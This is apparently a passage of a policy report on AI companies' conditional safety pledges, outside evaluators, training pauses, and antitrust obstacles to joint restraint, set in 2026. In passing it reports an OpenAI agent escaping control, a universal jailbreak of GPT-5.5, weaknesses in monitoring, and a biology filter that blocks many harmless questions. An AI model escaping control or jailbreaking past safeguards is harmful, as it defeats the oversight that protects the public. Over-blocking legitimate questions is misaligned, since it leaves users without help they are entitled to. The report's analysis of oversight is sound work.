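Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors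 can ask to speak to more staff.

Judging by the programme's published terms, OpenAI hasn't yet done what Altman promised, though it may well expand the programme. Outsiders could establish this within days because Altman's promise was specific and Apollo published the details of its access. Few other safety pledges are as easy to check.

It is harder to say how much of OpenAI's programme is due to Anthropic. Altman's reply is unusually direct evidence of imitation. But METR and Redwood had already tested OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company between 21 July and 11 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the November programme to the White House Accord when announcing it. Mowshowitz noticed that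 the announcement left out Altman's promise.

OpenAI's terms improved between the two programmes. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In the later programme, Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which is closer to what Anthropic had granted METR in October. OpenAI may have been matching Anthropic, or the assessors may have asked both companies for the same thing, as METR's October proposal to developers suggests.

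The other developers have done less. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Google, Meta and xAI also signed the Accord. By signing, they accepted some form of independent evaluation, but none of the three appears to have announced embedded evaluators by early December.

### Has one company's retreat caused another's?

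OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened safety rules in the spring of 2025. In April, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI now gave testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM linked the change to OpenAI's competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on nearly finished models.

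OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework the same month, adding its clause on careless rivals. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people on a large scale, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. Adler complained that the new framework no longer required OpenAI to test fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose.

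In May, Anthropic also narrowed its commitment to protect model weights from employees who try to steal them. *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform* reports that about a week before activating this level of protection, Anthropic exempted theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not sure it was, because outsiders don't know how many employees have such access. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would require it, before it reached the third. Obsolete found that Anthropic had reached the third level without fully defining the fourth.

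OpenAI's retreat in April may not have caused Anthropic's in May, despite the timing. Asked about the missing definition, an Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had changed how its levels worked in October 2024, six months before OpenAI revised anything. Anthropic may also have exempted insiders simply because it was about to need the protection and could not yet provide it.

Anthropic explicitly gave competition as a reason for its larger retreat in February 2026, but Kaplan cited how fast rivals were moving, not a rival that had just abandoned a similar promise.

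No other company appears to have publicly used Anthropic's revision as an excuse, as GovAI feared. OpenAI's new principles, released two months after the revision, left out its earlier promise to stop competing with a careful rival, but only the timing links that omission to Anthropic's revision.

A company that weakened its safety measures because a rival had would have good reason not to admit it, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened. Still, the known cases suggest a problem that matching clauses don't address. A company can cut its testing to keep up with fast rivals even if those rivals are careful, and proof of their good safeguards would not give it more time to test.

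### When Anthropic held a model back and OpenAI did not

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners, so that those partners could repair their computer systems before everyone had access to such a capable hacking tool. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing this.

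OpenAI did not match the delay. In April it released GPT-5.5, which Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes as nearly as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse dangerous requests and allowed them only from vetted users. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past such refusals in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

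Outsiders could see that OpenAI had released its model while Anthropic was holding one back, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI's filters protected as well as Anthropic's delay. Anthropic later chose a similar approach. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. Amodei said the release came then because stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready. GPT-5.5 may have added some pressure, but there's no direct evidence of that.

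Amodei also describes a safety measure that rivals did not match. Anthropic filters questions about biology so strictly that it blocks many harmless ones, and he says competitors sometimes win customers by advertising that their models are more permissive. If he is right, competition can discourage safety measures as well as spread them, but this is his own account, and he does not say how much business Anthropic lost.

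Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best models within weeks of each other at the US government's request, so the restrictions don't show that either company was matching the other. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. The White House had no specific legal power to insist. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that concerns about cyberattacks then blocked Fable's deployment in June, and that later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet. Altman told his staff that the government would approve customers one by one.

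### The pauses and delays of autumn 2026

OpenAI's September pause followed the escape of one of its own agents and was not conditional on what any rival did. OpenAI had already paused some training in August. Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September, less than two weeks before the second pause, but the escape explains the timing better.

OpenAI has held back one model over safety concerns, but it did not stop its releases for long. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. The next day Altman introduced a new line of always-on agents and OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade to another of its models, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). By 26 November OpenAI had released two more models, which Mowshowitz's *AI #196* calls Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

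OpenAI said on 18 November that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. Twelve days later, it complained that it had acted without the assurance about rivals that pledges conditional on competitors' behaviour are supposed to provide. The danger was inside its own systems, which probably made waiting for rivals seem less sensible than it would for a more distant risk.

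Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off the pre-training of its next model, in which the model learns to predict text, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the training delay.

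This delay does not depend on rivals either. Anthropic will extend it if its own safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, whatever OpenAI or Google does.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, with the aim of slowing recursive self-improvement. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

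If each model starts work on the next one immediately and a new model appears every 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 16 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 67 to 100 per cent. If Anthropic already spent two weeks testing a model before letting researchers use it, the 14-day wait might not add any delay.

Acting alone, Anthropic was willing to do roughly a fifth of what Amodei thinks is right. This is consistent with a collective action problem, since a company that waits 90 days while its rivals wait none could lose most of a short lead, but also with Anthropic wanting to try the rule out first. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days, although METR's embedded team might be able to.

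One change in Anthropic's position does fit the idea that companies find restraint easier when a rival has gone first. The Next Web reports that on 5 June Anthropic called for the leading developers to slow down together but stopped short of pausing alone. OpenAI then paused, and by late November Anthropic was delaying a model alone. But the change may have had other causes. Between June and late November, METR also reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Amodei said the delay was meant to hold the company to a higher standard.

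Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced a delay in response to either company, and Google released a new model, Gemini Neon, in November. Google may be doing more than is visible. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on a safety framework for several weeks. He gave no details. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else.

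### Why else might companies hold back?

Legal pressure grew throughout the autumn. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state also proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies that month. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, added a category for catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. A company that expects such rules has reason to adopt its own version early, to influence the law and to look responsible in court.

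Employees had asked for something similar in a July open letter, which called for developers to be able to control the pace of frontier AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Amodei and Kaplan signed it, Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI's signatories included its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If staff at both companies wanted the same thing two months before Amodei's September essay, their employers could have moved in the same direction without reacting to each other.

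The stock market is harder to defend as an explanation. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It announced its delay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's price is weak evidence, but investors clearly did not punish the announcement. In September, Altman suggested that OpenAI might postpone its own listing to concentrate on safety.

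Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the companies genuinely hold many of their views about safety, but that commercial considerations are also a major factor. The companies need to raise money while cheaper models with public weights, many of them Chinese, are catching up. According to a Mozilla report from September, those models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

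Commercial interest explains the companies' support for new rules better than it explains their delays. Strict rules might burden cheaper competitors, but a delay gives those competitors time to catch up. If Mozilla's estimate is right, six weeks is about a third of the gap between them.

The incidents best explain OpenAI's actions, because the company was responding to failures it had already found and disclosed. Anthropic's motives are harder to separate because it had just listed its shares, new laws were coming, METR had reported a sharp acceleration, and its chief executive had spent the autumn urging other developers to slow down.

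### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei would say that this record leaves out much of what matters. He argues that good practices spread because other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, talented people prefer responsible employers, and detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the whole industry. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate these effects because they are often implicit and uncoordinated.

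That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because outsiders cannot see what candidates tell OpenAI when they turn down jobs there. The best public example, Altman's promise on evaluators, came within a day of Anthropic's pledge, too soon for recruitment to have had much influence.

Mowshowitz likes the recruitment mechanism but suspects that its signals are unreliable. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever practice Anthropic is known for. The company that lost the candidate may then overestimate how much recruits care about that practice. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

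Adler accepts that competition can make some products safer. When a model is unreliable, customers complain, and once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one quickly. But this pressure does not ensure that every developer becomes safe enough, and for some dangers, one that falls short can cause a disaster. He calls this the adoption problem, and argues that a race to the top needs regulation that raises the minimum safety standard for every developer.

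Amodei and Adler differ mostly in emphasis. Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and Adler acknowledges that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, claimed that a race to the top would suffice. The cases above support Adler on how quickly and fully developers match one another. Even OpenAI's promise on evaluators, made within a day, had led to only a partial match two months later.

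Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally because he thinks Anthropic's best practices are too weak to justify the faster race that comes with spreading them. He adds that a company can lead a race to the top from second place. Amodei concedes that this works to some extent but says the forces involved are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier.

The main question is how much more influence a developer has when it is in front, because the extra influence has to justify the extra speed. The history of safety frameworks counts against Amodei here. Anthropic published the first one, which became its most widely copied safety measure, in September 2023, when it was behind OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was the leading model. Amodei could answer that METR and the governments at Seoul did much to spread the measure, but then its spread owed less to competition than his theory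 suggests.

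## What could still defeat a verified pledge?

Even if an assessor that everyone trusts could tell Anthropic exactly which safeguards each rival uses, and Anthropic applied its clauses about rivals as written, the public might still be in danger.

### Matching at a level that is too low

Even if an assessor confirms that five developers monitor all their AI agents, the monitoring may not be enough. METR, for example, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring.

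Carmakers in Europe worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, although they could have. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. An inspector checking only whether the companies matched each other or complied with emissions law would have passed them all.

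Anthropic's matching clause partly addresses this problem, because it applies only if every close rival can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. If those arguments are sound, the level Anthropic has to match is high enough. Anthropic's upleveling clause and OpenAI's downward clause contain no such test. The test also depends on someone being able to recognise a sound argument. OpenAI warns that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Mowshowitz found no explanation in Amodei's November essay of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely.

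A better reply is to have assessors measure results. They could report how often a skilled attacker gets past a monitor, and developers could say in advance what rate they would accept. People would still disagree about the right rate, but they would at least be arguing about whether the safeguard is good enough.

### Rivals that stay outside

Some capable developers may never agree to verification, and under Anthropic's matching clause, just one of them could release Anthropic from its duty. The most likely holdouts are developers in China and companies that publish their models' weights, two groups that overlap. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article.

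A pledge that some competitors haven't joined could still hold for a while. Suppose the participants are six months ahead and produce a new model every 90 days. If they add a 60-day wait to each cycle and the outsiders don't, the lead shrinks by 60 days with every model and is gone after three. A longer wait would use up the lead in fewer models, but the total delay would still be 180 days, the same as the original lead. If Amodei's estimate is right, American companies acting alone could therefore slow down by a total of six to 12 months before a Chinese developer caught up.

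In September Amodei had hoped for more time, writing that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. To get two years, the participants would have to widen their lead or persuade the outsiders to slow down too. Amodei wants to try both. He supports restrictions on advanced chips for China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's outputs. He also wants democratic governments to seek coordination with China on safety.

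The calculation may be too pessimistic, because outsiders who learn partly by copying the leaders would slow down when the leaders did. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, particularly if the question is whether China would keep advancing the frontier on its own.

A pledge also protects against some dangers better than others. Each careful participant removes one possible source of agents that escape control, whatever developers outside the pledge do. But filtering out help with biological weapons does much less good once anyone can download an equally capable model without those filters.

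China has reason to be wary of joining. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper *China Daily*, which called the proposal in Amodei's September essay a club with "membership rules" drafted before the guest list was announced. The complaint is partly fair, because the essay called for both safety cooperation with China and keeping China behind, so a Chinese developer that joined would be agreeing to stay second.

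### Findings that come too late

An accurate finding about a model helps less if the developer has already replaced the model. In 2026 outside checks and new releases took these lengths of time:

| Check or release | Time |
|---|---|
| Outside reviewers' comments on an Anthropic Risk Report | 30 days, under Anthropic's policy |
| METR's investigation inside Anthropic | 11 weeks, plus one week to publish |
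| METR's doubts about the models Anthropic had on 15 July | Public after 16 weeks |
| From GPT-6.1 Sol to its successor | Eight weeks or less |
| From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 21 to 25 weeks, for two steps in version number |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Four in about five weeks |

The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* dates the release of Fable 5.2 to November, and the Gemini count comes from Freedom Bunker. Some of these releases may be small updates or variants of one model, so the table probably exaggerates how fast the underlying models change. Even so, a written review can be finished between two releases, while an investigation as deep as METR's takes about as long as the interval between them.

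Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would help here. An 11-week (77-day) investigation would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and it would take far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted.

Assessors can also concentrate on things that change more slowly than models, such as a company's protection of its weights, its rules for who may switch off monitoring, and its honesty with reviewers. A finding about these could be useful for months, particularly if the assessor gives it an expiry date. But assessors would still have to examine the newest model to learn whether it had picked up a dangerous goal in training.

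### The company judges its own trigger

Anthropic's pledge binds it only if its rivals are careful enough, and OpenAI's releases it if a rival is careless enough, but each company makes that judgment itself. Neither has set a penalty for judging wrongly. With OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it instead, an outsider could not identify a mistake. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Nicholas Felstead (2026) objects that OpenAI never set any criteria for that promise.

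Better verification reduces the scope for a convenient misjudgement but does not eliminate it. METR's findings on Anthropic's research were the best evidence anyone had, but they did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

When a company breaks its word, employees leave, journalists notice, and regulators trust it less. But a company would be most tempted to misjudge whether a trigger has been met when obeying it meant losing the lead, and a damaged reputation may seem minor by comparison.

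A company could name an outside body to declare whether the trigger applies, and promise to act on that declaration unless it publishes its reasons for refusing. It could also agree to pay a fixed sum if an arbitrator finds that it ignored the trigger. That contract would be safer with its own trustees or an insurer, for example, than with a rival, because a contract between rivals to delay products could be illegal.

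### Checkers who need the companies they check

An assessor has a reason to be lenient if the developer can dismiss it. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it depends on them for access. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let developers choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that the chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics that the company was still working out how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

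A regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a charge on the whole industry, so that they would not lose work for reporting bad results. Evaluators might still be lenient. They would have to get along with the company's staff every day, and they would probably hire people who had worked at AI companies or hoped to, since few others know enough to do the job.

Access also creates a security risk, because each evaluator is one more person whom a thief could trick or bribe. METR has already had an access key stolen. Developers can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on company computers and take out only their conclusions, as METR's embedded team largely does. However, the less evidence evaluators take out, the more rivals have to rely on their judgement. Mowshowitz thinks that even a company with nothing else to hide has a strong reason to avoid giving full access, because it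 has intellectual property to protect.

### Why antitrust law makes joint restraint risky

Any of these repairs would be easier if developers could agree on them. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

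Felstead thinks a joint pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. Developers would tell each other when a model failed a safety threshold, and all would stop until they had dealt with the risk. But rivals who agree to stop making something are restricting output, which is one of the main things the Act is meant to prevent.

Exchanging information can also be illegal, depending on what companies share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes technical facts, such as a model's vulnerabilities or a method of attack, from plans about capabilities, training investment and release dates. The technical facts resemble the warnings about hackers that companies already exchange, while the plans are much closer to what a cartel would want to know. This is a problem for a promise to delay while in the lead, because the company has to know how far along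 its rivals are. A promise to match safeguards depends more on technical facts, which are legally safer to share.

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that decides alone is in a stronger position. Felstead uses OpenAI's Charter to show the difference. A promise to "stop competing" with a careful rival might count as OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI also promises to assist the rival, which presumably requires the rival's consent, and the two may then have an agreement to restrict output.

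On that reasoning, Anthropic's clauses look fairly safe, because Anthropic responds to what its rivals do without needing anything from them. The exposure probably grows the more companies' promises refer to one another. If two companies each promised to be careful only if the other had made an identical promise, they would solve the problem of circular pledges, but their promises would closely resemble a contract.

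### The lawsuit and the officials' answers

AI developers can be sued over a public pledge. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an agreement to slow down on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

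Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. That should worry any company considering a public pledge that invites rivals to follow. But the companies' later conduct seems to help their defence. Google released four frontier models by the middle of November, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement in September to slow down.

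OpenAI faces a lawsuit for agreeing to slow down. Eight states have separately asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted protection from new competitors. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety.

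Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the other agency, the Department of Justice, also thought existing law was sufficient, but he invited developers to bring him specific concerns. According to Mondaq, he alluded to a 2014 statement in which both agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. In September, his department was reported to be considering new guidance on AI safety. Companies would learn from such guidance when the agencies intend to sue. It could persuade a court, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

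### What Felstead and other lawyers propose

Felstead (2025) argued in the Lawfare article *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating even if they would win. He would change the law as little as possible.

Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output. Felstead would extend it to restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, such as a pause after developers discover a dangerous capability, provided the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could also exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.

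His third proposal needs no legislation. The two agencies could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024 and add explicit protection for safety research. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them, so he might support this even though he distrusts an exemption. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether the department would object.

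Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for an engineers' ban on competitive bidding. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition.

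John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had trapped themselves by how they described their plan. He said they could have proposed joint safety protocols, with any slowdown as a side effect. This is good advice for anyone designing verification. Developers could agree on what an assessor checks and how it reports, then let each company decide alone how to respond to the published results. This arrangement suits a unilateral matching pledge and is specific enough to submit to the Department of Justice in advance.

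None of this would make an explicit joint pause legally safe. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing statutes offer only partial protection and therefore argues that companies need to involve the government.

### Amodei's five principles

A legal minimum avoids the antitrust problem because the government imposes it. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), even the four subscribers say they don't object to companies asking for regulation.

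Amodei set out five principles for such a law on 30 November 2026. They would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives them in detail:

- Risk assessment: developers assess the risk when they start training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before general release. They also publish serious incidents.
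- Testing and auditing: a government body or an accredited third party tests models and audits developers. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block a model's release, training or internal use.
- Embedded evaluators: every company admits them to check what safety measures it has and how it applies them.
- A speed limit: developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
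- Standards that rise with capability: the authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without the safety and security that level requires.

Federal law would be a minimum in most of these areas, so states could set stricter rules. A company that obeyed federal law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

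Three of the five principles bear directly on the difficulties above. Assessments at the start of training and internal use would be timed to each model's development, whereas the regulatory framework that Anthropic published in June required a risk report only every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Accredited testers would depend less on the companies they test. The last principle concerns whether safeguards are adequate for the model, which can't be determined by comparison with rivals.

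Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two would constrain developers. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, or even Anthropic, given its separate framework for California's law. Others object to the whole approach. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had thought about how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

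Anthropic's own draft bill was weaker than these principles. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce use an evaluator's assessment to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz argues the government should be able to stop a model first and go to court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. The draft also took its definition of catastrophe from California law, which requires $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Cimino said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that ideas such as pacing were too new for the company to have drafted as legislation.

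### OpenAI's shared standards

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. The company wants proof of sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold, as well as limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Those limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own capabilities improve. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead.

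InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Outsiders also cannot check perplexity, the proposal's preferred measure of capability. Without an enforcer, the standard depends on each company believing that the others will comply, which is the same weakness as in the pledges it is supposed to improve on.

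OpenAI made one promise that doesn't depend on anyone else. The company said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. It did not describe what evidence would lead it to stop.

### Would a law replace the pledges?

If Congress enacted Amodei's principles and an agency enforced them, OpenAI's downward clause would lose most of its purpose, because OpenAI could not relax a safeguard below the legal minimum however careless a rival was. A fixed minimum also stopped the decline in the earlier example of two developers that misjudged each other. Anthropic's duties to delay would matter less too, because an agency could hold back an unsafe model regardless of whether its developer was in the lead or every rival was careful.

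A law would also give each developer a reason to expect its rivals to be careful, even before it had seen any evidence about them. The strength of that reason would depend on enforcement, and a fine as small as California's might not deter a company in a close race.

Pledges to match upward would still be useful. A legal minimum reflects what legislators understood when they wrote it, and companies may find better protections soon afterwards. The European carmakers treated their legal minimum as a maximum, at least until the Commission caught them. A pledge to match upward works against that, because if one company did better, another would have to follow. Liability also helps if, as Amodei proposes, a careless company can't defend itself by showing that it obeyed the law.

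An American law would not bind a developer in Beijing, so the calculation about the six-to-12-month lead applies to a legal speed limit as well as a voluntary one. Unlike a pledge, a law would bind American companies that haven't joined. But Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026, and the president had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Amodei argued in September that legislation takes time and that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.
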